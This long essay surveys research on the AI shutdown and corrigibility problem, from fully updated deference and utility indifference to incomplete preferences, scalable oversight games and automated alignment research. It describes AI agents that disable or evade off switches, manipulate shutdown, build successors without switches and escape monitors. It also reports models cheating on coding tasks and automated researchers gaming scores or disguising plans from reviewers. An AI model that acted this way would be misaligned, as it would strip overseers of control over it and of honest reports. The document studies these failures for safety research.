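An off switch is most useful when something else has gone wrong, which is exactly when Carey's faulty robot has no reason to obey. He thought it important to consider systems whose obedience requires much less to be correct, such as one small, verified module. His example is extreme because the error makes the robot certain that the risky action is good. If the robot had given even a small probability to the true reward function, it could have learned something from Harriet's orders, but its designers would have had to include that function among the possibilities it considers.

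Learning what a person wants may be difficult even when her preferences are simple. *Book Review* recounts an example of Russell's in which a robot has good evidence that someone values paperclips at 80 cents, though she values them at 80 cents at weekends and 12 cents on weekdays. If the robot never considered that her preference might depend on the day, it would never learn this, however much evidence it had. But if it considered every possible pattern, it could learn only what she wanted at one particular moment in one particular room. Russell concedes that there is "no working example" of an AI that solves this kind of problem.

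### Learning first, then ignoring the switch

A robot that defers to people because it is uncertain about their preferences has a reason to become certain, even if its code has no errors. MIRI's essay *updated deference* calls this the problem of fully updated deference. An AI that wants to satisfy human preferences, and knows that people understand them better than it does, could let people switch it off. But it might satisfy those preferences better by avoiding shutdown, observing people to learn what they know, and then acting on that knowledge. Once it has nothing left to learn from them, it has no further reason to defer.

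In the example of the papers in the hall, suppose Robbie can disable its switch, find out for certain whether the papers are rubbish, and throw them out only if they are. That is worth 6, compared with 3.2 for deferring to a Harriet who is wrong 20% of the time. Even if investigating lowers the value by 1, Robbie does better by not deferring to her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues listed as a limitation of their game that pressing the switch was the only source of information. They wrote that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn from those sources and then decide.

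If Robbie learns what Harriet wants, she has lost control over her papers but nothing else. But its idea of what she wants could be wrong in a way that no observation corrects. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* illustrates this with an AI that is sure people want the universe filled with paperclips in their favourite colour. Its makers try to shut it down, arguing that it doesn't yet know the colour, so it should let them fill the universe with what they like instead. The AI asks them what their favourite colour is, and once it knows, it has no reason left to defer to them.

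Even before it has finished learning, the AI has a reason to avoid being switched off if it foresees that it will know enough later. According to *updated deference*, designers can't solve this problem by convincing the AI that it has nothing more to learn. The AI has no reason to let humans take over unless it can learn about its true goal from their behaviour, and in that case it can learn from them and then take over itself. Doubt that it can't resolve makes no difference, because the AI averages over the remaining possible goals and pursues the result as a fixed goal.

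Russell disagreed in an exchange with Yudkowsky, published in the 2022 essay. He thought the objection misunderstood the proposal because the paperclip AI is completely certain of something false. He said a properly designed AI would start with only weak opinions about what people want, and would act cautiously and ask permission while it still had something to learn. If all it wanted was to keep observing, and this was guaranteed to be harmless, he saw no problem with letting it continue. He added that if the AI ended up slightly wrong about human preferences, but people still got 99.9% of the value they would have got had it been right, they would probably be far better off than without its help.

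He also rejected the complaint that designers would only be replacing the problem of specifying human values with that of specifying how to learn them. Making that replacement is real progress, because someone who can't guess the square root of a trillion-digit number can still write down a method for finding it.

Yudkowsky agreed that learning values was probably much simpler than writing them out. But he pointed out that an AI stops asking questions when it no longer expects the answers to be useful enough to justify asking, which may be long before it is certain. He also expected any learning rule that people can currently state to settle on something far from human values. In his view, even a perfect rule would only make correction unnecessary, without ensuring that people could correct the AI if they had made a mistake.

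The 99.9% in Russell's reply refers to what people end up with, so he assumes that the error stays small when the AI optimises hard. A description of human preferences that is right about 99.9% of ordinary cases doesn't guarantee this, as Gao's reward models showed. Designers would need some way to tell whether their error would stay small under hard optimisation.

The essay concludes that the two men disagree about whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody can correct. Russell's argument works if this can't happen, and Yudkowsky's works if it can. I think this is right, and it means that the AI's uncertainty about those preferences protects people only if the designers have already got the learning rule roughly right. Robbie's makers can test their rule by seeing whether Harriet is happy with her house after a year, but the builders of a superintelligence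 have to know that the same rule still works for decisions no human has ever faced.

### Making the robot indifferent

In 2015, Soares and three co-authors studied a more direct way to make an AI accept shutdown, which doesn't require it to know what people want. They called this the shutdown problem. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, supposed that programmers have a first attempt at a goal for the AI's normal work, which they don't fully trust, and another goal that rewards it for shutting down. A utility function gives each outcome a score, and the problem is to combine the scores for these two goals into one function that meets five requirements:

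1. The AI shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to cause the press.
4. It has an incentive to build other systems, including its own successors, only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

A fixed reward for shutting down can't meet these requirements. If Robbie expects 8 points from a day's cleaning and only 5 for shutting down, it has a reason to hide the button. If shutting down earns 10 points, it has a reason to get someone to press the button, which it might do by breaking Harriet's crockery. To remove both incentives, the two values would have to match exactly, even as the points Robbie expected from cleaning changed.

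An AI penalized for deception or for blocking the shutdown button would still search for ways around the penalties, which is the weakness Demski saw in impact measures. Soares and colleagues wanted a system that doesn't run such a search, and compared using penalties to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns the bread.

Stuart Armstrong, one of the co-authors, had proposed a technique called utility indifference. Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes the aim as an AI that wants to keep its switch working but doesn't want either to cause or to prevent a press. In the version that Soares and colleagues analysed, the AI receives its normal score if nobody presses the button. If someone does, it receives its shutdown score plus

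*f* = E[normal score if not pressed] − E[shutdown score if pressed].

When Robbie expects 8 from cleaning and 5 from shutting down, the compensation *f* is 3, so it expects 8 either way. If it comes to expect 20 from cleaning, *f* becomes 15. Robbie therefore never has a reason to give up anything to make a press of the shutdown button more or less likely, however intelligent it is. But the compensation has two serious side effects.

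One objection is that Robbie has no incentive to make sure shutdown works. Suppose Robbie is building a helper and could gain a tenth of a point by leaving out its off switch. If someone then pressed Robbie's button, the helper would go on working, and the shutdown score would fall from 5 to −1,000. But *f* would rise to 1,008.1, so Robbie would expect a total of 8.1 whether or not the button was pressed, and would leave the switch out. For the same reason, an AI that can rewrite its own program would have no incentive to keep the part that shuts it down. The LessWrong entry *utility indifference* attributes this objection to Yudkowsky and Benja Fallenstein, and concludes that nobody should put a minus sign in front of a utility function.

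The other side effect is that the AI tries to manage the news. Suppose it will get 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it just watches, it expects 5. But it could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only if the coin landed heads, so the expected normal score without a press would be 10. Since *f* makes a press worth the same amount, the AI expects 10 however the coin lands, and it builds the arm. For the same reason, a household robot might arrange to be switched off whenever it burned dinner.

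Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might stop the AI from managing the news. They thought the problem with successors was harder, because the compensation that causes it also makes the AI indifferent to shutdown. They also acknowledged that the goal of shutting down is hard to define. For example, an AI putting up a building might endanger people nearby if it let go of all its heavy machinery at once.

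An ordinary cleaning robot can't build helpers or rewrite its own program, so the most serious defect of utility indifference might never appear in it. A superintelligence could probably do both. Even if utility indifference worked perfectly in every household robot, developers would learn almost nothing from this about whether a superintelligence's successors would have off switches.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward score can meet all five requirements in every environment that has both a shutdown action, after which the system earns no reward, and a tampering action, which permanently replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice as large as any ordinary one. A system that maximises its total reward would tamper and avoid shutting down. The paper therefore proposes several separate rewards in a strict order, so that the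 system considers its task only after it has satisfied the safety rewards. A household robot designed this way would not interfere with its helper's ability to switch it off, however much more cleaning that would let it do.

But Soares and colleagues had warned against making an AI put preserving its shutdown behaviour above all other goals, because it could spend enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. Strict priority also means that the safety rewards must still measure the right thing in a system that would sacrifice everything else to increase them slightly.

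### No preference about when to stop

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has tried to identify exactly which assumptions make shutdown difficult. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), he considers an agent that can press its own shutdown button or prevent someone else from pressing it. He makes six assumptions about the agent's preferences and how it plans. For example, he assumes that its preferences are transitive (if it prefers *A* to *B* and *B* to *C*, it prefers *A* to *C*) and that it plans by reasoning backwards from its last choice. He then proves that the agent will reliably prevent the press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and will reliably cause the press if it prefers what it expects to happen after one.

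The agent would leave the button alone if it had no preference between the two outcomes. But Thornley shows that this lack of preference is very fragile if the agent's preferences are complete, which roughly means that any lack of preference is an exact tie. If such an agent is indifferent between a short working life and a long one, even the smallest improvement to the long one makes the agent prefer it. Utility indifference was meant to keep the tie exact by continually adjusting the compensation.

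Thornley proposes giving up completeness instead. He would train an agent to have preferences between trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths. A trajectory is a possible working life of the agent, and its length is the time until shutdown. If Robbie is going to run until noon, it would rather clean three rooms than two. But it has no preference between cleaning three rooms by noon and cleaning six, or even sixty, by evening.

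Suppose Harriet will probably switch Robbie off at noon, and Robbie could spend an hour hiding the remote control that she uses for this:

| Robbie's choice | Rooms clean if switched off at noon | Rooms clean if switched off in the evening | Chance that it stops at noon | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the remote alone | 3 | 6 | 80% | 3.6 |
| Hide the remote | 2 | 5 | 10% | 4.7 |

An ordinary robot that maximises the number of clean rooms hides the remote, because it then expects to clean an average of 4.7 rooms instead of 3.6. Thornley's robot compares only outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time. If it leaves the remote alone, it cleans three rooms instead of two when it stops at noon, and six instead of five when it stops in the evening. It therefore prefers to leave the remote alone, whatever the chance that it stops at noon. Thornley describes such agents as behaving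 as if they were certain that they couldn't affect the chance of shutdown at any moment.

This doesn't require the agent to have good values. A robot that wants to fill the house with paperclips would also let Harriet switch it off, because spending time on the remote would gain it nothing and leave less time for paperclips. Thornley thinks this makes his condition easier to train than obedience or morality, which depend on complicated human preferences. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that Thornley's agent, unlike Russell's, doesn't need to be uncertain about its objective.

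### Training a gap into the preferences

Thornley defines an agent as lacking a preference between two options if it chooses between them at random. To train an agent to do this, he gives it a series of similar tasks and reduces its reward when it chooses to run for the same length of time as in an earlier task. The agent can't remember its earlier choices, so it can't simply alternate between lengths.

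Suppose a series has two tasks, each worth a reward of 10, and the second reward is halved if the agent chooses the same length of life both times. An agent that always chooses the longer life gets 10 + 5 = 15. One that tosses a coin each time gets 20 in half of all series and 15 in the other half, an average of 17.5. The training therefore favours choosing lengths at random, but the agent still gets more reward by working well within whichever length it chose.

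Thornley and his co-authors tested the method on simple agents in gridworlds like the ones Turner used, and reported that it worked well. The result shows that ordinary trial-and-error training can produce the pattern. But a gridworld agent can't reason about why its reward goes down. A more capable system might work out that it is in training and choose randomly only then, so the gap in its preferences would have to persist even when it understood the training.

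Another assumption is that resisting shutdown always sets back the agent's task, however long the agent runs before shutdown. Thornley argues that it will, because resistance uses time, energy or computation that the agent could have spent on the task, and any amount is enough. But if hiding the remote happened to clear a shelf, so that Robbie got slightly more done by noon and slightly more by evening, Robbie would hide it. Carey found the same weakness when his robot could reuse the parts of its button.

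A commenter on the shutdown problem described how a very capable AI might avoid shutdown without sacrificing anything. The AI's job is to make money for its owner. It persuades the government to pay a monthly stipend to everyone who runs a money-making AI, and afterwards its owner no longer wants to switch it off. The commenter couldn't say whether this AI was doing its job or bribing its owner. A rule against sacrificing profit to stay running wouldn't stop it, because it hasn't sacrificed any.

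### Wentworth's objection

Agents with incomplete preferences can also make foolish trades. If Robbie has no preference between a morning's work and a day's work, it could swap a good morning's work for a day's work, then swap that for a slightly worse morning's work. It can avoid this by making a plan and sticking to it. Some philosophers consider it irrational to let past choices affect later ones like this, but Thornley replies that doing so only has to be possible. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks this kind of planning might undo the whole proposal.

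In an earlier essay, "Why Not Subagents?", Wentworth treated an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee of subagents, each with complete preferences and a veto. The committee might reject each of two changes on its own, even though every member would gain, or at least not lose, if both happened with the right probabilities. Members who think ahead will agree in advance to both changes with those probabilities. The more such deals they make, the more the committee behaves like a single agent with complete preferences.

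Wentworth applied this to the off switch in *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*. Suppose that in every hundred days, Robbie works badly on 30, works well on 30, and is off on 40 because Harriet has pressed the button. Robbie then arranges to be switched off on the 30 bad days. To compensate, it prevents 30 of Harriet's presses and works well on those days. It is still off for 40 days in every hundred, but it now works well on the other 60. Robbie has improved its results while keeping shutdown just as frequent, but Harriet no longer decides when it happens.

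A commenter asked why this was bad if the probability of a press stayed the same. Another replied that people want a button so that they can choose when to press it. Robbie makes one mistake if it stops itself on days when Harriet wants it to work, and another if it keeps working on days when she wants it off. These mistakes don't cancel out, even if they are equal in size.

Thornley answered that planning of this kind can fill a gap in an agent's preferences but can't reverse a preference it already has. His agent already prefers leaving the remote alone to hiding it, because hiding it means fewer clean rooms for any given length of time before shutdown. The committee's deals could change this only if the agent first treated some outcomes as impossible and later treated them as possible, which he didn't expect a competent reasoner to do. Someone, apparently Wentworth, replied that they were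 also "reasonably optimistic", but that choosing a different decision rule wouldn't automatically solve the problem.

I find Thornley's answer fairly convincing when each act of resistance by itself sets back the agent's work. It is less convincing if a superintelligence can combine many actions into a plan that helps its work overall, no matter when it is shut down. Robbie's plan for the hundred days is such a plan if getting switched off on bad days takes almost nothing away from its work.

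The argument also depends on whether an agent's life includes the systems it builds. If Robbie writes a program to run the heating and Harriet then switches Robbie off, the program may keep running. If Robbie's life is defined only by its body, that life ended when Harriet switched it off, and Robbie had no reason to give the program an off switch. Thornley's proof needs a definition of shutdown that includes everything the agent has built. That is easy for one robot in one house, but not for a superintelligence that has spread its work across thousands of other systems.

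*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) tries to combine Thornley's approach with Russell's. It treats the shutdown problem as a special case of an assistance game, in which the AI is trying to help a person whose preferences it doesn't fully know. The AI can defer to the person as well as block or cause a shutdown. This would give the AI a reason to consult people, whereas Thornley's agent only lacks a reason to resist them. But the approach also brings back Russell's assumption that the AI can learn from what people tell it without settling on a wrong conclusion.

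*ShutdownMod* (2026) cites work by Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish that found some leading language models with unfinished tasks resisted shutdown, so the incentive to resist is not only theoretical.

### Corrigibility as the only goal

All of these designs give the AI some other goal and try to stop it from interfering with shutdown. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, would instead have developers train an AI to want only to be corrigible. It would obey the people in charge in careful, low-impact ways, tell them when something might be going wrong, and keep them in control. Harms described this proposal, called Corrigibility as a Singular Target, in an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in October 2025.

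Harms thinks combining corrigibility with another goal is fragile. An AI that also wants to cure cancer has a reason to stay on until it has found the cure, and its corrigibility has to override that reason every time someone tries to shut it down. A robot with his design would clean the kitchen only because Harriet had asked it to. If she told it to stop halfway through, stopping would leave no part of its goal unsatisfied.

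Unlike Barnett's robot, Harms's has no moral values. It wouldn't shove a toddler aside to reach a stain, but only because Harriet wouldn't want it to. If she did, nothing in its goal would forbid it. The law and the neighbours provide some protection against a cruel owner of a household robot, but they would provide much less against someone in charge of an obedient superintelligence. The proposal therefore needs both the operators and the AI to remain trustworthy when they have far more power.

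It also means that Barnett's robot could work well without providing evidence for Harms's design. The robot combines corrigibility with moral constraints and a cleaning job, a mixture Harms expects to fail in a more powerful system. Someone who agreed with Harms would want to see a robot without that mixture succeed.

Harms can't be sure that training would produce corrigibility and nothing else. He says developers can tell very little about what drives a trained system. A robot might learn to want Harriet's approval, because obedience usually earned it during training, and still want her approval once it could get it without obeying her. He also thinks almost all current training rewards models for persisting, gaining resources and avoiding shutdown, whatever else it is meant to teach them.

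Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, argues that training for corrigibility might not have to be exact. As *The Veto Variable* explains his view, training that rewards deference and penalises avoiding shutdown could bring a system close to corrigibility, and a nearly corrigible system would help people fix whatever was still wrong. For example, a robot that wants its owner to know about its faults will tell her about most of them, including some that affect its obedience.

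This works only for faults that the robot recognises. If it has learned to want approval and mistakes that for corrigibility, it may help Harriet repair every fault except this one, for much the same reason that the paperclip AI asked only about colour. *The Veto Variable* says that no existing result settles whether training tends to produce corrigible systems or systems that protect their goals from change.

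Harms calls his proposal extremely dangerous and thinks slowing the development of more capable AI would be much wiser. He said in the interview that essentially nobody was then working on corrigibility full-time and that no benchmarks, training runs or papers had tested his idea in practice. It was therefore unknown whether developers could train even a household robot to have corrigibility as its only goal.

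## Using each aligned system to align the next

A method that would fail on a superintelligence could still be valuable if it produced a human-level system that people could trust, because that system could help them find a better method. Barnett's idea was that developers could put many copies of it to work on the next one, which he compared to discovering that people can create more researchers whenever they want. The robot's solution would then have to work for only one step of a longer plan:

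1. Developers align a system whose work they can still check.
2. They use copies of it to study how to align a slightly more capable system, and to supervise that system's training.
3. When they have good enough evidence that the new system is aligned, they use it to align the one after it, and so on.

Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, thinks this is the better path to focus on. He used to judge the difficulty of alignment by how hard it would be for people alone to align a superintelligence. He now considers that the wrong question, because people first need only an AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He expects this to be much easier, and he argues that anyone who could align a superintelligence directly could also build one. This path also matters because if AI starts to accelerate AI development while safety research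 still depends on a few slow humans, the humans will probably run out of time.

At each step, the helper has to be competent at alignment research and willing to do it honestly, and the people who rely on it have to be able to check it. A housekeeping robot could honestly report every glass it breaks and still be unable to tell whether a new training method would make its successor deceptive. Since Barnett's robot has roughly human intelligence, its makers could perhaps build a research assistant by the same method. But a research assistant could be dishonest in ways that don't arise in housework, such as reporting only the one experiment in five that worked.

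Current models already sometimes cheat or misreport their work. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, cites tests that the models' developers ran on impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples.

A system's honesty and people's ability to check its work can partly replace each other. People could use a system they didn't trust if they could check every result, or accept results they couldn't check if they had excellent reasons to trust the system. Carlsmith considers getting good research even from a system that is scheming against its makers, but he finds this scary and thinks it would probably require very good ways of checking the work.

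### How errors accumulate

Suppose each handover has a 95% chance of preserving alignment, independently of the others. The chance that ten in a row succeed is then about 60% (0.95¹⁰). If each handover has a 99% chance, it is about 90%. For a 99% chance that all ten succeed, each would need a chance of about 99.9%. Developers may not know in advance how many handovers they will need, and at 95% each, the chance that all of them succeed drops below half at the fourteenth.

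The handovers are unlikely to be independent, however. The chance that all of them succeed is the product of each one's chance of working given that all the earlier ones worked, and those chances can rise or fall. They rise if early success shows that the method is sound. In the extreme case, the method has a 95% chance of working at every level and a 5% chance of failing immediately, so all ten handovers succeed with probability 0.95. The chances fall if each system is harder to check than the one before. If they start at 0.99 and drop by 0.01 each time, the tenth handover succeeds with probability 0.90 and all ten with probability 0.57. A developer who had seen only the first two or three handovers could hardly tell which case applied.

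The calculation also assumes that a system which has gone slightly wrong stays wrong. Christiano thinks it might not.

### Whether a helper would repair its own flaws

Christiano's essay, also called *Corrigibility*, uses the word to mean more than accepting an off switch. He wants AI systems that help him find out whether he built the right AI, correct any mistakes, stay informed and remain in control, and that make sure all his AI systems keep helping in these ways. When its overseer presses the off switch, such a system stops because the overseer wants it to, so nobody has to balance its incentives.

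*A broad basin of attraction around human values?* quotes his argument about successors. Most agents would rather build agents that share their own preferences. If such an agent has a distorted version of its overseer's preferences, it will pass the distortion on, and later agents may distort it further. But a corrigible agent wants its successors to share the *overseer's* preferences, even if it doesn't know exactly what those are. Suppose Robbie wrongly believes that Harriet likes the windows open all night. If he is corrigible and helps to train the next robot, he will want the trainers to ask her instead of trying to preserve his belief.

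Christiano describes this as a broad basin of attraction, in which a system that starts anywhere near corrigibility moves closer to it. This could greatly change the handover calculation. Suppose again that an aligned system has a 5% chance of producing a flawed successor, but that a flawed system and its overseers have an 80% chance of repairing the flaw at the next handover. After ten handovers, the probability that the newest system is aligned is 0.94, and it stays there however many more handovers follow. Without repairs, it would be 0.60 after ten handovers. The argument depends on the 80% figure, which is invented.

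Some flaws might be impossible to repair, like the error in the software update that left Viking 1 unable to receive another. A corrigible system will still accept corrections if it has most kinds of flaw, but not if the flaw makes it unwilling to be corrected.

*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* describes the basin as an abstract picture of ordinary engineering, in which people test a design, understand its problems and devise fixes. Corrigibility keeps the AI from interfering with this process. If that is all it does, people still have to find and understand the flaws, however well-meaning the AI is. One commenter, who had once argued for something like the basin, came to believe that there isn't much of one, but still thought that a roughly human-level AI could be very useful as long as it believed itself to be aligned.

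It is also unclear how a system would get into the basin. Christiano suggests that corrigibility might emerge automatically from training a system to satisfy people's immediate preferences. Harms denies this, though he agrees that an almost corrigible system would probably help people make it more so. *The limits of corrigibility* goes further and claims that, outside a few simple examples, strong corrigibility requires working out what human values are, and that this matters more as the AI's decisions become more powerful and longer-term. A household robot can keep Harriet informed without a theory of her values, but a system that advises a government for decades has to choose which of many facts to mention, and almost any choice will influence what people come to want.

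### Weak supervisors and strong students

Every step of the plan requires someone to supervise a system more capable than themselves. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using small language models in place of people. They trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels, including the wrong ones. They then compared that model with the same large model trained on correct answers. For example, if the small model scores 60%, and the large model scores 80% when trained on correct answers but 70% when trained on the small model's labels, the labels have recovered half of the 20-point gap.

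On ordinary language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its supervisor was only as good as GPT-2, a model from 2019. When Burns and colleagues also rewarded it for confidence in its own answers, even where they contradicted the labels, it recovered nearly 80%. Larger students copied fewer of their supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did, which is encouraging for the stepwise plan.

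The results were much worse on the task closest to alignment, predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people would prefer. The students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap there. Burns and colleagues concluded that plain training on human feedback would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

They also tested the stepwise plan by putting two models of intermediate size between the smallest and the largest, with each model supervising the next. This helped a good deal on chess puzzles, where accuracy kept rising with the size of the final model instead of levelling off. It helped only slightly on language tasks, and not at all on predicting people's preferences. Smaller steps seem to help when the problem is the size of the gap between models, as in chess, but not when supervision works badly even across small gaps.

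Burns and colleagues acknowledged that a superintelligence would differ from these students. It would probably model human behaviour very well, so it might imitate a human supervisor's mistakes more easily than GPT-4 imitated GPT-2's. GPT-4 had also been trained on a great deal of text by people who knew the right answers, whereas nobody has written down what a superintelligence would need to know. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) later derived limits on how well a student can do. The supervisor has to be accurate on new cases, its confidence has to match its accuracy, and the student mustn't train on the supervisor's labels for too long. Burns and colleagues had already seen students of much weaker supervisors improve and then get worse within a single pass through the data.

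None of these students was trying to deceive its supervisor. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied what happens when the stronger system is. They had language models play four games between an overseer and a system trying to get past it:

- In Mafia, five villagers try to identify the one player who is secretly eliminating them.
- In debate, a judge decides which of two debaters is telling the truth.
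- In a coding game, an overseer looks for a hidden fault that another model has planted in a program.
- In a wargame, an AI at a fictional company tries to escape while a second AI monitors it.

Engels and colleagues rated the players as chess players are rated, on the Elo scale. If the overseer's rating in a game is *G* and the other system's is *H*, the overseer wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

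They measured how these ratings rise with a model's general ability, then calculated what would happen if trusted models oversaw stronger ones in a chain. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. More steps make each one easier but add another chance to fail. As an example, suppose that game ratings rise one for one with general ability, that the overseer has a 400-point advantage over an equally capable opponent, and that the final system is 800 points more capable than the first overseer:

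| Number of steps | Chance of success at each step | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 85% | 27% |

The plan works best with four steps here, but it still fails two times in three. If a system trying to get past an equally capable overseer has the advantage, extra steps don't help, and the best plan is a single step, which will probably fail.

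Engels and colleagues estimated success rates of 9.4% in the wargame, 10.0% in the coding game, 13.5% in Mafia and 51.7% in debate, using the best number of steps for each game and a gap of 400 points in general ability. The debate figure is barely above the 50% that a judge would get by tossing a coin. The rates were lower for wider gaps.

These figures assume that the stronger system is already trying to escape, which Barnett doesn't expect, so they don't estimate how likely his plan is to fail. They suggest how well oversight would work as a second line of defence if alignment had failed at some step. They are rough even for that purpose, because Engels and colleagues instructed the models to deceive, and because they measured single steps and multiplied the results, though real steps could depend on one another. In the coding game, more capable models succeeded more often in planting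 a fault that worked, but they weren't any better at hiding it.

### Automated alignment researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports a test of whether an AI can do alignment research. In the study, which came partly from Anthropic, copies of Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten known failures in small language models, including deception, flattery and seeking power. Five copies worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each one read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the small model for about half an hour on a single processor and received a score, then shared the result for the others to build on. The copies never saw the test questions and couldn't train on a stronger model's answers, and the researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the small model's other abilities.

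For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also improved the model on a separate test that the copies had no information about. The methods chosen for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. This is direct evidence that these methods are somewhat robust to scale, though the larger models were far less capable than the researchers studying them.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety to propose methods. Each had up to eight hours, and they took 6.4 on average. The best AI method beat the best human one on all seven failures for which people had proposed anything. But the people had one attempt and no feedback, while the AI's result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. Giving the AI a human idea to start from didn't change its performance.

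The part of the study closest to Barnett's plan had a weaker model align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 158 on a general index of capability against Sonnet's 156. Sonnet tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set, with only about 2,400 examples, brought the early version to 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

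This shows that one small handover can nearly work by one measure. But Sonnet was optimising for the same audit that produced the 65%, and the early version had already received some alignment training. Chen and colleagues caution that such audits are only proxies for how a model behaves in use, and they didn't check whether the improvement would survive extensive further training on other tasks. People had also chosen which ten failures to look for, so Sonnet could not have fixed one that nobody had thought to test.

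The automated researchers rarely cheated, as far as anyone could tell. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%) as involving cheating. In 26 of these, a researcher had resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance. Others had built training data that imitated the test or tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer, and some had done more than one of these. Only one of the 39 ranked in the top three for the failure it targeted, and Chen and colleagues excluded it. But they point out that their automated researchers weren't trying hard to avoid detection. Opus 4.8 also confirmed the cases of cheating, so the researcher and its inspector probably shared some blind spots.

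### Judging whether the research is right

Yudkowsky objects to such plans because alignment proposals are harder to verify than most other work. Someone who plays chess badly can still see who won a game, but nobody can safely test a proposal for aligning a superintelligence by trying it. If developers train a helper to produce proposals that people approve of, they will get proposals that are convincing but not necessarily correct. A commenter debating Barnett described an extremely persuasive assistant that always asks permission before doing anything unusual. It asks in whichever way is most likely to get approval, so the rule about asking offers almost no protection.

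Bowkis and colleagues argue that the plan could go wrong even if the helper has no hidden aims. At each step, people must estimate how likely the next system is to be scheming. This requires judgements that people are systematically bad at, such as how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a large one. Training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. Some of the remaining errors will be ones no human would think to look for. For example, a helper might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", and the model would know from the name that it was being tested.

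Correct results can also add up to a wrong conclusion. Suppose ten papers each double the odds that the next system is safe. If they are independent, together they multiply the odds by 1,024. But suppose all ten rely on one theory of how models behave. If the theory has a 10% chance of being wrong, and the papers would look equally reassuring in that case whether or not the system was scheming, then together they can multiply the odds by at most 10. Copies of a single model are especially likely to produce papers like these because they share the same training and ways of reasoning.

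In most sciences, later results expose such mistakes, as when experiments eventually undermined physicists' belief that an aether carried light. Bowkis and colleagues fear that people would deploy a misaligned system before such results exposed the mistake.

Carlsmith replies that some alignment research is easier to judge than the rest. Some of it only has to improve a metric. Much of the rest resembles biology or physics, where people have a good record of checking claims by experiment or proof. Conceptual work is the hardest to judge, since people can assess it only by thinking about it, as in philosophy. He would automate the experimental work first and use it to make the conceptual work easier to check. Automated researchers could run enormous numbers of experiments on detecting scheming, on how weaker judges can assess stronger systems, and on how behaviour carries over from tasks people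 can judge to tasks they can't.

Chen's study supports the first part of this answer, since the automated researchers did well when they had a benchmark score to improve, but it doesn't test the rest. Bowkis and colleagues would also say that somebody still has to decide at every handover whether experiments on the current system apply to the next one, and that people can't check this kind of judgement. Carlsmith's plan works if experiments can make that judgement much more reliable before the stakes become very high. He thinks there is a real chance of this, but that failure is also plausible.

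Even if they can, the experiments may take too long. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay argued that developers can ultimately measure progress in capabilities by something as simple as revenue, and can recover from a failed attempt, while alignment depends on fallible human judgement. Capabilities research might then be inherently easier to automate, however hard people worked on alignment. Chen and colleagues similarly worry that alignment could improve more slowly than capability, because their experiments took half an hour each, but more serious failures may appear only after a system has been working for days.

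In *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak doubts that people could carry out the steps in order. He expects AI to improve unevenly and spread through the economy as it improves, so there would be no pause between the arrival of an AI that is an expert researcher and the widespread use of powerful AI. By the time anyone had a superhuman AI safety researcher, other systems would already be doing work in which they could cause great harm. He also doubts that the researcher would find a single insight that solved the problem, because safety needs many overlapping protections, some of which take years to install. He would rather developers always devote a fixed, sufficiently large share of their computing power to safety than wait for a trusted system to take over the work.

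## Whether a superintelligence would be the same kind of system

Barnett's stepwise plan relies on assistants that do what people ask and seem to have few other goals. If a superintelligence would be a more capable assistant of the same kind, methods that work on a household robot have a fair chance of working on its successors. But greater capability might bring persistent goals that the robot never had. Barnett and his critics disagreed about this in 2023, and much of the rest of their dispute follows from that disagreement.

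### Knowing about the off switch

In the December 2023 thread, Barnett brought up Yudkowsky's old prediction that developers would have to solve the off-switch problem by the time an AI had situational awareness. He was apparently referring to Arbital's *Big-picture strategic awareness*, which describes a consequentialist agent that comes to understand that it is an AI running on a computer and that the programmers around it are agents it can model. According to the article, once the AI realises that it can't act after someone shuts the computer down, it can be expected to start working out how to prevent this. *Big-picture awareness*, a copy on LessWrong, advises developers to have workable solutions to corrigibility ready by then, because the first line of defence is an AI that isn't looking for ways past its defences.

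Barnett thought language models had made this prediction hard to defend. The models could describe their off switch and didn't resist it, so either the prediction was wrong or developers were close to a solution. A commenter, apparently Eli Tyre, replied that the article was still basically correct because its key word was "consequentialist". He thought language models were close to knowing their situation in detail but were "at best, barely consequentialist".

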